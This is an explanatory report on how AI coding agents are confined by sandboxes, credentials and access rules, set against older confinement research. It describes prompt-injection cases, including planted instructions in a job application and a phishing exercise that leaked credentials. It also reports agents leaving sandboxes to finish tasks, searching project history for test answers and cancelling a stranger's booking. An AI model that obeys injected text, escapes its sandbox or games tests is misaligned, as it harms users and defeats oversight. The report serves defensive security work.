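# Securing the software that AI agents operate, and training models to write secure code

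## What it means to secure a system that an AI agent operates

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to complete a task over many steps. An agent edits files, runs programs and contacts other computers, while a chatbot only returns text for a person to read. The agent often holds the passwords or keys that its actions require, so a mistake or an attack can delete data or send it to a stranger. Engineers try to reduce this risk by limiting what an agent can reach and by removing flaws from the software around it, much of which agents now write.

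### One coding task from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for personal computers, handles a programmer's request. In its example, the programmer asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The request first goes to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the permissions in force, the name of the current folder and the request. It sends the prompt over the network to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the README. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request from the programmer can lead to hundreds of tool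 calls. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, but the main product is usually the changed files on the programmer's disk.

Engineers can limit access at nearly every point on this path. They can start by restricting the tools. For example, an agent with a read-only connection to a database cannot alter the records, whatever text the model produces. Before a command runs, the harness can refuse it or ask the programmer to approve it. While the command runs, the operating system can confine it to a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and networks it can reach. An egress control can restrict which outside addresses the command contacts, and a filter can inspect a tool's output before it enters the prompt. Developers can also train the model to produce fewer harmful requests, but training does not reduce the model's access.

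A coding agent normally runs with all of its user's permissions. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's in-house red team, therefore treats three limits as mandatory: blocking connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the project folder, and writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are. Configuration files need this protection because they can contain commands that run outside the sandbox. The team also recommends keeping secrets such as access keys out of the agent's environment.

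NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these rules, not only the harness. A harness can inspect a command before launching it but can't see the programs that the command starts, so an approved script may call a tool that the harness would have refused. Operating-system rules cover every process in the sandbox, but some of an agent's tools may run outside it. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, must enforce their own limits. A programmer who hears that an agent runs in a sandbox should therefore ask which of its tools the sandbox covers.

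### Three sources of harm

*How we contain Claude across products* describes Anthropic's safeguards for its own Claude models and where those safeguards have failed. It sorts risks by whether they come from the user, the model or an outside attacker.

A malicious or careless user can direct an agent to do harm. Anthropic's examples include a request to bypass an annoying check and a destructive command that the user does not understand.

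A model can also take a harmful action that nobody requested. As models become more capable, they misread situations and make obvious errors less often, but they find more unexpected routes to a goal. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Agents also take harmless actions that nobody requested. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a measurement in which they did so at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. None of the access-control papers in the survey addressed that behaviour.

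An outside attacker can attack the harness or the network by conventional means, or can use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent reads. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a job application. The candidate has hidden a line in the document telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. He warns security professionals against equating this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which someone types a command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately. A language model receives a single sequence of text fragments and predicts the next one, with no built-in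 distinction between an instruction and a document, so prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix.

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges gets to act on their behalf. The designer should assume that a successful injection is as bad as handing the attacker the agent's tools, and should rely on safeguards outside the model to restrict what those tools can do. David C also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to the level of the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an agent would have no access to privileged tools while reading email from strangers.

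Anthropic's three categories can overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving a prepared prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the agent sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker's instructions arrived as the user's own, so the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic remain effective in such a case. These limits work even when the cause is unknown, because a key that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it.

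### How an agent differs from an ordinary program

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026) describes agents as hybrids of language models and conventional software that inherit the security concerns of conventional software. Operating systems have confined untrusted software for decades, but the established methods assume that somebody can know in advance what a program is for. For example, the developer of an Android app picks its permissions from a fixed list, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether the app needs them.

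The permissions an agent needs can change with each request, because its actions are not fixed in code beforehand. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 of a software project, saying that the work is done. The agent needs to open one page and write in one box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose its permission to write. The system has to derive the new permissions from an English sentence when the agent's context may already contain hostile text. Clearing the context would be safe, but the agent would lose the information it had gathered.

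An agent also receives new instructions while it works, and many of them are legitimate. A tool's documentation, for example, should change what the agent does. The closest precedent Christodorescu and colleagues find is a web page that loads code from other sites. Browsers handle this by identifying each script's source and restricting the script accordingly. Current agents have no reliable record of where an instruction came from and no reliable way to give some instructions less authority than others.

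*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a later version of the same work, responds by treating the model as an untrusted component. Its action boundary consists of every interface through which the agent can read files, run commands, use the network or change stored data. A reference monitor checks each request that crosses the boundary against a policy. The monitor, the policy and the operating system beneath them form the trusted computing base, which must work correctly for the rest of the system to be safe. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reaches the same position by comparing the model to a computer user, because an operating system should stay secure even when its users fall for phishing.

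One reason to put the monitor outside the model is that small failure rates add up over many attempts. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Real models can do much better. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which it has since replaced, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. That is good protection against a casual attacker but too weak for a company's most valuable keys.

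One difficulty with an external monitor is that somebody must write its policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that it captures what the user meant, and leaves that problem open. An agent with permission to edit a project can ruin the project without breaking a rule. The model's training therefore still matters a good deal for what the agent does within its permissions, even if the security of everything beyond them should not depend on that training.

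### The vocabulary of flaws and damage

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner forbids. NIST, the United States standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability* in its glossary, and several include faulty procedures and controls as well as faulty code. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of, and NIST calls an attack that exploits one a *zero day attack*.

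The public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives a number to each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A second public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists the types of error behind these vulnerabilities. One type can be the root cause of many CVE records, according to CWE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. CVE-2025-59536 is a flaw in Claude Code that allowed code from an untrusted project to run before the user had agreed to trust the project. Its type is CWE-94, code injection, which occurs in many kinds of products. Anthropic addressed flaws like CVE-2025-59536 by waiting until the user consents before reading a project's configuration.

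Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Anthropic separates the likelihood of a failure, which better training and safeguards have reduced, from the blast radius, which grows as companies give agents more to do.

### Confinement and the design principles of the 1970s

The problem of running a useful but untrusted program is older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives data to a service, a program that belongs to somebody else. Systems of the time could stop the service from accessing the customer's other data, but could not easily stop it from leaking the data it was given. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. A leak generally leaves the customer no sign that it happened, unlike a wrong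 answer, which leaves evidence in the service's output.

Lampson sorted the ways a service can leak a customer's data into three classes. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the service has good reason to send, such as its bill, in which it could encode a few bits of the data. Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended as communication, such as variations in the machine's load.

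Lampson's strictest remedy, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program. He thought this impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He allowed calls to other programs if each one was trusted or itself confined. He proposed masking for the legitimate and covert channels, in which the caller determines everything the confined program puts into them. For example, the customer would compute the bill from a published price list, as in an ordinary purchase order. Masking covert channels might require the system to slow the program down or generate spurious disk activity, and a customer who found that too wasteful could settle for a cap on the rate of leakage.

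A failure in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, is a modern example of a leak through a legitimate channel. The agent could send data only to destinations on an allowlist, which had to include Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a file could cause the agent to send a user's documents to that service under a stranger's account. The allowlist checked the destination but not the account. Anthropic added a proxy that relays network traffic and accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. This is masking in a limited sense, because the agent no longer chooses whose account receives the data.

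Lampson also assumed that a confined program would keep nothing from one call to the next. Many agents now keep notes and memory files between sessions, and an instruction injected into one of these files reloads every time the agent starts, a problem Anthropic expects to grow.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. They offered eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

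| Principle | Rule and reason | Example in agent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep protection small and simple. Normal use does not reveal its errors, so people must find them by inspection. | Standard isolation software held at Anthropic, while a proxy the company wrote itself failed. |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule permits it. A wrongful refusal soon comes to light, and a wrongful grant may not. | NVIDIA advises refusal by default for actions that no rule covers. |
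| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object. | A harness that checks only the command it launches misses the programs that the command starts. |
| Open design | Let reviewers examine the mechanism, and keep only the keys secret. | Anthropic published the code of Claude Code's sandbox. |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys, so that no single deception is enough. | NVIDIA advises company-wide prohibitions that a user's approval cannot override. |
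| Least privilege | Give each program and user the least access that the job needs, which limits the damage from an error. | An agent that only reads a database gets no permission to write to it. |
| Least common mechanism | Minimise what users share, because any shared part is a possible path between them. | Agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts. |
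| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine. | Users who see many approval requests pay less attention to each, Anthropic found. |

Saltzer and Schroeder regarded the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a closer look. They were less sure about two ideas from physical security. Comparing the effort a break-in takes with the attacker's resources works for guessing passwords, but nobody can reliably estimate how long it will take to find a programming error. Recording break-ins instead of preventing them is hard because an intruder can often erase the traces. An attack through an agent may leave no trace of a break-in at all. Anthropic observes that after an injected instruction has led an agent to send data out, the request appears in the log as successful and authorised.

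### Why containment and secure code belong together

The sandbox, the harness and the reference monitor are also software, and can have vulnerabilities of their own. Rashidi confirmed four patched CVEs that affect production agent tools. One was in runc, a program that starts containers (isolated environments that share the host computer's operating-system kernel), and it allowed access to the host's files from inside a container. The hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 introduced a category for coding agents, and contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targets: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules required an entry to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, and excluded entries that only got a model to produce forbidden text.

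Agents also write much of the world's new software. Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, which engineers then review, up from 25% in October 2024 (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* attributes that figure to Anthropic's finance chief and cautions that some companies count new code while others count shipped or AI-assisted code. These percentages don't measure quality. Anthropic also builds the harnesses and proxies that contain Claude, and Claude very likely wrote some of that code. A flaw that an agent introduces there can weaken a later agent's sandbox, and an agent that writes or repairs code well can prevent or fix such flaws.

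### What each kind of evidence can establish

Saltzer and Schroeder called security a "negative kind of requirement". To prove that a system prevents all unauthorised use, one would have to show that its designers had anticipated every threat, and no single kind of evidence shows that.

Analysing a system's design can show that a forbidden action cannot take place, whichever model the system uses, provided that the policy is right, the monitor works and no request can bypass it. The analysis cannot show that a particular product meets those conditions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks and finds insecure information flow in every one, which makes a good case for securing that flow. But it examines the attacks in retrospect, and no one has rerun them against systems built to the recommended design.

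Controlled experiments test actual products and measure how often attacks succeed. In Anthropic's experiment, the attack succeeded in 24 of 25 runs, which proves that one prompt defeated one configuration. A series of failed attacks would prove much less, because the next attacker may try something else. Rashidi adds that researchers have almost never tested isolation designs and permission schemes against one another on a shared benchmark, so readers cannot tell from the published success rates which to prefer.

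Anthropic's usage records show that, outside experiments, users approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so we can't tell from the approval rate alone how many approvals were careless.

Incident reports show that a failure can happen in a deployed system, and they often identify which safeguard failed. They are a poor guide to how often failures happen, because companies choose what to publish and usually don't report the number of uneventful sessions, and because the leaks Lampson worried about most leave no sign.

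## How sandboxes confine an agent

Programs use a computer's disk, network and memory through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each request to the kernel, such as to open a file, is a system call. Linux has about 340 system calls and tens of millions of lines of kernel code behind them, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026). A flaw in that code can give a confined program control of the whole host, the computer that runs the sandbox. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a confined program can reach.

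An agent can also leak data through ordinary system calls, without attacking the kernel. Its sandbox therefore needs rules for file and network access as well as a strong boundary around the kernel.

### Levels of isolation

The lightest option is a process sandbox. The agent's commands run as normal programs on the user's own system, but the operating system removes some of their permissions. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) explains how Codex enforces the same rules in three ways. On a Mac, Codex writes a policy for Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS. The policy denies everything by default, then allows the command to read files and write inside the project folder. On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap, a small program that gives the command a read-only view of the disk, except for the project folder, which is writable. On Windows, Codex starts the command under a restricted identity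 and sets file permissions for that identity.

Process sandboxes on Linux often also use Landlock, which limits the files a program can use, and seccomp, which limits the system calls it can make. Codex combines bubblewrap with seccomp by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The coding tool Cursor combines Landlock with seccomp.

A process sandbox shares the kernel with the user's other programs and usually lets the agent read most of the disk. It fails if a kernel flaw lets a program regain the rights the sandbox removed, or if the policy permits too much. It adds very little delay, and the agent can use the tools the programmer has already installed. shayon.dev describes a process sandbox as adequate for a laptop, where the expected problem is a helpful agent that sometimes gets confused. That assumption leaves out prompt injection, which NVIDIA regards as the main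 threat to coding agents.

A container uses Linux namespaces to give a program its own process list, files and network connections, and control groups to cap its memory and processor time. The program still runs on the host's kernel. Docker, the best-known container software, adds a seccomp filter that blocks 40 to 50 system calls and allows about 300. Isolation fails if a permitted call leads to an exploitable kernel flaw, or if the software that sets up the container has a bug. Runc, the standard program for that job, had three flaws in 2025 that let a container write to protected parts of the host's disk.

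Containers start quickly and run most Linux software unchanged, but they are easy to weaken by accident. Developers building a second sandbox inside a container sometimes turn on Docker's privileged mode, which removes the seccomp filter and the restrictions on devices. The nested setup can be less secure than one ordinary container.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, places a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is itself an ordinary program, written in the memory-safe language Go. It carries out about 200 Linux system calls on its own and makes only about 70 kinds of call to the host. A separate process opens files on its behalf. An attacker would first need a flaw in the Sentry and then a way through the few host calls that remain. Even the root user, who has unlimited rights inside the sandbox, has no such rights on the host, as gVisor's developers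 Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, point out.

gVisor is slower than a plain container because the Sentry has to intercept every system call, and programs that read and write a lot of data suffer most. Some software also needs changes. Perot and Chen ran three agents in gVisor, along with their browsers and language models, but had to give some of the containers fixed network addresses because Docker's usual way of finding them by name did not work.

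A virtual machine runs its own full kernel, called the guest kernel. The hypervisor uses the processor to keep the guest's memory separate from the host's. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, imitates the disks and network cards that the guest expects. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to find a flaw in the monitor, the hypervisor or the processor to reach the host. Together, these three are a far smaller target than the Linux kernel.

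A microVM emulates only a few devices, so it can start in a fraction of a second. A full virtual machine emulates more hardware, which makes it slower to start and gives an attacker more code to probe. Both need memory for an extra kernel. Operators can avoid most of the startup delay by starting one machine, installing the software, saving a snapshot and restoring copies of it. Some microVMs lack features that users want. Firecracker, designed to run thousands of short jobs on one server, cannot give a guest direct access to a graphics processor, while Cloud Hypervisor can.

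### Limits on files

Most coding agents can write only to the workspace, the folder that holds the current project. Links make this rule harder to enforce. The workspace may contain a symbolic link, which points to a file elsewhere, so Anthropic advises developers to follow the link before checking whether the location is allowed. Hard links, which give one file two names, are harder to handle. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs each agent in its own microVM. The product's file rules check only the name, so an agent can change a file outside the workspace if the workspace already contains a hard link to it.

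The workspace also contains files whose code runs later. A Git hook, for example, is a script that runs when a programmer saves a change to the project's history, and some editors start tasks when someone opens a folder. If an agent alters one of these files inside the sandbox, its code can run outside the sandbox with the programmer's full permissions. Zed, which makes a code editor, warns that some command-line prompts run Git every time they appear, so the altered code may run without the programmer deliberately doing anything.

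Codex makes a project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only, even where the rest of the workspace is writable. Docker's clone mode goes further by giving the agent a private copy of the project inside the microVM and letting the programmer decide which changes to bring back. The agent can still read the original folder, including any passwords stored there.

### Limits on the network

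An egress proxy relays a program's outgoing connections and blocks those to destinations its rules do not permit. It is reliable only if the program has no other way to reach the network. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a community project that grades sandboxes, scores each protection's strength from 0 to 4. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains that a proxy setting scores 1 because programs can ignore it, while a sandbox with no network device scores 4.

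Docker runs its proxy on the host, outside the microVM, and sends all outgoing TCP traffic (which includes most web connections) through it. Docker blocks UDP, another common type of traffic, unless the user allows it. It also controls lookups of site names, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up. NVIDIA recommends restricting these lookups for the same reason.

Codex has a proxy too, but users can easily misunderstand its settings. Network access is off by default. If a user turns it on without turning on the proxy, commands can connect to anything. With both on, the allowlist starts empty, and deny rules override allow rules. The proxy also blocks connections to the user's own machine and local network unless the user makes an exception. OpenAI cautions that an attacker who controls a site's DNS records may still get around this block, and recommends a lower-level network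 control where this is a concern.

An allowlist can permit more than its author intended. Since documents leaked from Claude Cowork through an approved address, Anthropic has described each entry as a "capability grant", because it lets the agent use every function available at the listed address. To fix the leak, the company put a proxy inside the virtual machine, because its servers could not distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An agent that took control of the virtual machine's kernel could probably interfere with this proxy, whereas it would need a further escape to reach a proxy on the host.

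File and network limits also depend on each other. If the network is open, any file the agent can read can leave the machine. If the agent can write anywhere, it can add a command to a startup file, and that command will later run outside the sandbox with full network access. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, either a file rule that hid the employee's credentials or a network rule that blocked the outside address would have prevented the leak. If the attacker had found a way to use an approved address, as in the Cowork case, only the file rule would have stopped the leak.

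### A package installation, layer by layer

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a chart to a web page, and the agent runs a command to install a charting package. The package manager downloads the package from a public registry, writes it to the project folder and runs its setup script. The programmer has probably never read that script, and anyone could have written it.

With Codex's default settings, the agent has to ask for approval because the command needs the network. The programmer could instead have set up a proxy with an allowlist like the one in Bike4Mind's *CLI Sandbox*, the manual for a smaller coding agent. That list includes the main package registries and code-hosting sites such as GitHub, so the proxy would let the download through. It would block and log any attempt by the setup script to contact a site that isn't on the list, but it would let the script send data to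 GitHub.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that in Codex, a setup script inherits the file rules of the package manager that runs it. The script can write to the project folder but not to the startup files in the programmer's home folder. The rules can also block harmless writes. Package managers often keep a cache in the home folder, and the programmer may have to make the cache writable before the installation works.

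A process sandbox that allows broad read access lets the script open the programmer's private keys. In a container, gVisor sandbox or virtual machine, the keys are absent unless someone has shared the folder that contains them.

Next, suppose the script attacks the kernel. A seccomp filter refuses the system calls on its list, such as one that loads a new driver. The script may instead use a permitted call to trigger a kernel flaw. In a process sandbox or a container, that call reaches the host's kernel. In gVisor it reaches the Sentry, and in a microVM it reaches the guest kernel, so the attacker needs at least one more flaw to get to the host.

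The installed package is still in the project folder when the agent finishes. If the programmer then runs the project in a normal terminal, the package's code runs outside the agent's sandbox with all of the programmer's permissions. Docker advises users to review an agent's changes before running the project, as they would a contribution from an untrusted stranger. This is sensible, but few people read the full source of every package they install. Perot and Chen avoid the problem by building an unfamiliar browser project in a temporary gVisor sandbox and running the finished program in another one.

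The cloud version of Codex installs packages in a setup phase with network access, and the agent then works offline by default. Codex removes the project's secrets before the agent starts. A malicious package could still do damage during setup, when its script would have both the secrets and a network connection.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google confine their agents

Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each of its three main products. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. The user's computer is not at risk, but Anthropic has to protect its own systems and keep customers isolated from one another. Most of its security review before launch went into the network settings, logins and control software it had built around gVisor, because gVisor itself had already withstood years of attacks.

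Claude Code runs on the programmer's computer. It launched without a sandbox and asked for approval before writing files, running commands or using the network. Anthropic later added a process sandbox, partly to reduce approval requests. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. It lets the agent read files and write to the workspace, and blocks the network by default. Its main weakness is that a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. An injected instruction or a careless approval can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

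Claude Cowork is for office workers, many of whom cannot judge whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic therefore chose a virtual machine as the boundary, which contains only the folders the user selects and does not depend on the user's judgement. The first version also ran the harness inside the virtual machine, so no outside process could grant exceptions. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the harness onto the host and left only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers, the add-on tools that run on the user's machine, onto the host, because some of them need to reach other programs there.

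Anthropic says that moving the harness had minimal security impact, since the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. This seems right for that code, but the virtual machine no longer limits what the MCP servers can do. Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which servers to allow.

Codex turns on its process sandbox by default, which blocks network access and limits writes to the workspace. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's stricter policy for its own staff, which requires the sandbox, lets the agent contact expected sites and requires approval before it contacts unfamiliar ones. The Codex sandbox may fail inside a Docker container, in which case OpenAI suggests turning it off and relying on the container.

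The sandbox in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, is off by default, according to Google's documentation. Once a user turns it on, the default Mac profile limits writes to the project folder but allows broad reading and network access, so the agent could still send the user's private files to a stranger. Users who want more protection can choose a stricter profile, a container or gVisor. In February 2026, shayon.dev reported that Claude Code's sandbox was also off by default. Two programmers who both use a "sandboxed" agent may therefore have very different protection.

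### The 2026 comparison of sandbox engines

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, partly fill the gap that Rashidi found in direct comparisons of isolation designs. They installed five products on one Linux server with default settings, and assumed that a single operator was running untrusted code on their own machine. They excluded attacks between customers who share a server and did not try to escape any of the sandboxes.

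The study uses six measures. Attack surface is the amount of kernel code that the sandboxed program can reach, and one test counts how many of 14 features used in past attacks are available. The leak test makes 28 attempts to learn details of the host. The hardening test checks which of seven standard Linux protections an operator could add without changing the product's source code. The other measures are published vulnerabilities, how quickly fixes reach users, and fuzzing, which is automated testing that feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it fails.

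| Product and engine | Risky features available (of 14) | Leaks (of 28) | Protections an operator cannot add (of 7) | Engine CVEs in 24 months (escape type) | Engine version supplied | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b, Firecracker microVM | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days | None |
| arrakis, Cloud Hypervisor microVM | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for 471 days | Tests exist but do not run |
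| microsandbox, libkrun microVM | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Updated every 1–3 months | None |
| gVisor | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 (0) | Current | Continuous |
| Daytona, runc container | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 (4) | Current | Two narrow tests |

The type of isolation clearly affected leaks. Daytona's container revealed the host's kernel version, its memory and the serial numbers of its disks, while two of the microVMs revealed nothing. The count of risky features is harder to interpret because a system call in a container reaches the host's kernel, while the same call in a microVM reaches the guest's. This makes 11 available features in Daytona more worrying than 11 in microsandbox.

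Some of the worst results came from decisions by the products' developers, not from the engines. Operators cannot add five protections to Daytona, four of them because it runs its containers in privileged mode. The arrakis developers had kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor through 12 newer releases. The version of e2b that customers install themselves, which is the one the results cover, lacked the fix for an escape-type flaw in Firecracker for at least 44 days. The makers of the three engines with escape-type flaws had published nearly all their fixes on the day they announced the flaws. Daytona had every recent runc fix, but its isolation was still the weakest of the five products.

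The vulnerability counts are weak evidence of safety. The count for libkrun is the lowest, at zero, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing or academic study of it, so the zero may only mean that few people have looked for flaws. They left libkrun out of their ranking for this reason. A count also depends on when developers report a flaw. gVisor's developers fixed four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before they received CVE numbers, so users who kept up to date had the fixes long before the flaws appeared in any count.

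A low CVE count can also leave out the code that matters most. The five engines had 11 CVEs in total over the two years, while the Linux kernel had about 3,500. Many of the kernel's flaws threaten a container directly, but in a microVM they mostly affect the guest kernel. A tight system-call filter does not rule out escape flaws. Firecracker has the tightest filter of the five, with only 55 permitted calls, yet both of its recent flaws were of the escape type. They were in Firecracker's own code, which the filter does not fix. Nobody has published a complete escape that uses the more serious of the two.

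Fuzzing gives some evidence about undiscovered flaws, but only if developers run the tests. Cloud Hypervisor's developers wrote 18 fuzzing tests, but their routine checks only confirmed that each one compiled. One test covered the component that contained the engine's escape-type flaw, which an outside researcher found by hand. The companies behind these engines may do more fuzzing in private.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine the measures into one score. Only gVisor fully met their standard for resisting escape, and no product met all four standards, which also covered leaks, added protections and updates. The differences of one or two CVEs are too small to rank the engines, and a developer could fix an outdated version in a day. The study is more useful for checking how a product is configured and updated than for choosing an engine. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*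 introduced a benchmark in March 2026 that tests the sandbox boundary itself.

### Guidance from AISI and NVIDIA

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, published its sandboxing software and guidance in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* in August 2025. The guidance divides isolation into three parts: the tools a model can use, protection of the host, and network access. Evaluators choose a level of isolation for each part based on the risk of the test. The toolkit offers Docker containers for simple tests, Kubernetes for larger groups of containers, and virtual machines for high-risk work.

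AISI keeps the model and the harness outside the sandbox and sends only commands into it, as Cowork now does. Evaluators can then change the sandbox without changing the rest of the test. But the harness has to read whatever comes back from the sandbox, so an agent could attack it through that output. AISI said it was preparing for agents that might try this.

In an experiment at AISI, network isolation did not stop an agent from learning who was running it. Researchers blocked all outside access except to the language model and asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent worked out the organisation's name, the operator's full name and part of the cloud set-up, and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research. Some of the clues came from the network settings and security certificates. None of this information left the sandbox, but an agent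 that knows it is in a government test might behave differently, and an attacker could use the same details to plan an escape.

NVIDIA's advice is for companies that use coding agents. Besides its three mandatory limits on connections, writes and configuration files, it recommends six further measures:

- Prevent the agent from reading files outside the workspace.
- Put the whole code editor in the sandbox, along with everything it starts.
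- Use a virtual machine to separate the agent's kernel from the host's.
- Ask for approval each time the agent needs an exception, because a single approval should not cover later requests.
- Supply secrets only when a task needs them.
- Clear out or replace sandboxes regularly, so that old code and secrets do not build up.

NVIDIA combines these rules in four tiers. The first is the company's list of sensitive files that no user can unlock. The second lets the agent read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. The third permits specific actions outside the workspace, such as reading one particular key. The fourth requires the agent to ask permission for everything else.

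The current products meet these standards unevenly. Codex's defaults satisfy the first two mandatory limits and much of the third, but its list of protected folders does not cover the settings of other tools, such as code editors. Gemini CLI's default Mac profile does not meet the limit on connections. Docker uses a separate kernel, as advised, but in its default mode the agent can edit configuration files that later run on the host. A microVM does not prevent this, because the user has deliberately shared the folder.

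### When isolation hides the agent from security staff

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. Security teams that considered Claude Cowork objected that this software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and Anthropic agrees. The software detects one large process, but does not detect which files the agent opens or which programs it starts. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but admits that the logs don't replace live monitoring.

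The objection is strongest for virtual machines. Commands in a process sandbox run as ordinary programs on the host, so a company's existing tools can usually observe them. A company that needs this visibility could reasonably choose a process sandbox for low-risk work, although the agent would then share the host's kernel.

For riskier work, it is better to keep the virtual machine and record what goes in and out of it. A harness on the host can log each command it sends into the guest, and a proxy on the host can log each connection. An agent inside the guest cannot easily alter either log. Someone still has to turn the logging on and read the results. Codex can export its approval decisions and tool results to a company's monitoring system, but does not do so by default. According to TechRadar's article, the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy gives credit for having logs but does not measure how soon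 anyone notices a problem in them.

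## How credentials and access rules limit an agent

A sandbox limits which systems an agent can reach, but not what the agent does with a service it is allowed to use. In August 2026, ABC Australia reported that a consumer agent running on Claude, while booking a gym class for its user, had cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked. According to CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, the gym's booking service did not check who owned a reservation before cancelling it.

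The agent's permissions specified which functions of the booking service it could call, but not whose reservations it could change. A stronger sandbox would not have helped, because the agent did not escape from anything. CoSAI recommends that every permission specify who is acting, what they may do, to which resource, and under what conditions.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an older failure of this kind at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on use of the programming language, and it had permission to write to the system directory where they were stored. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

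University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain that the operating system let the compiler write to the billing file but did not let ordinary users. A user could name the billing file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler would overwrite it. The system checked only whether the compiler had permission, which it did. The compiler held some authority from the user and some from its own job, and it wrote the debugging output with its own authority when it should have used the user's.

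The incident convinced Hardy that computers needed capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies an object and grants access to it. Under such a system, the user would have to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file. Ordinary users would hold no capability for the billing file, so they could not pass one to the compiler.

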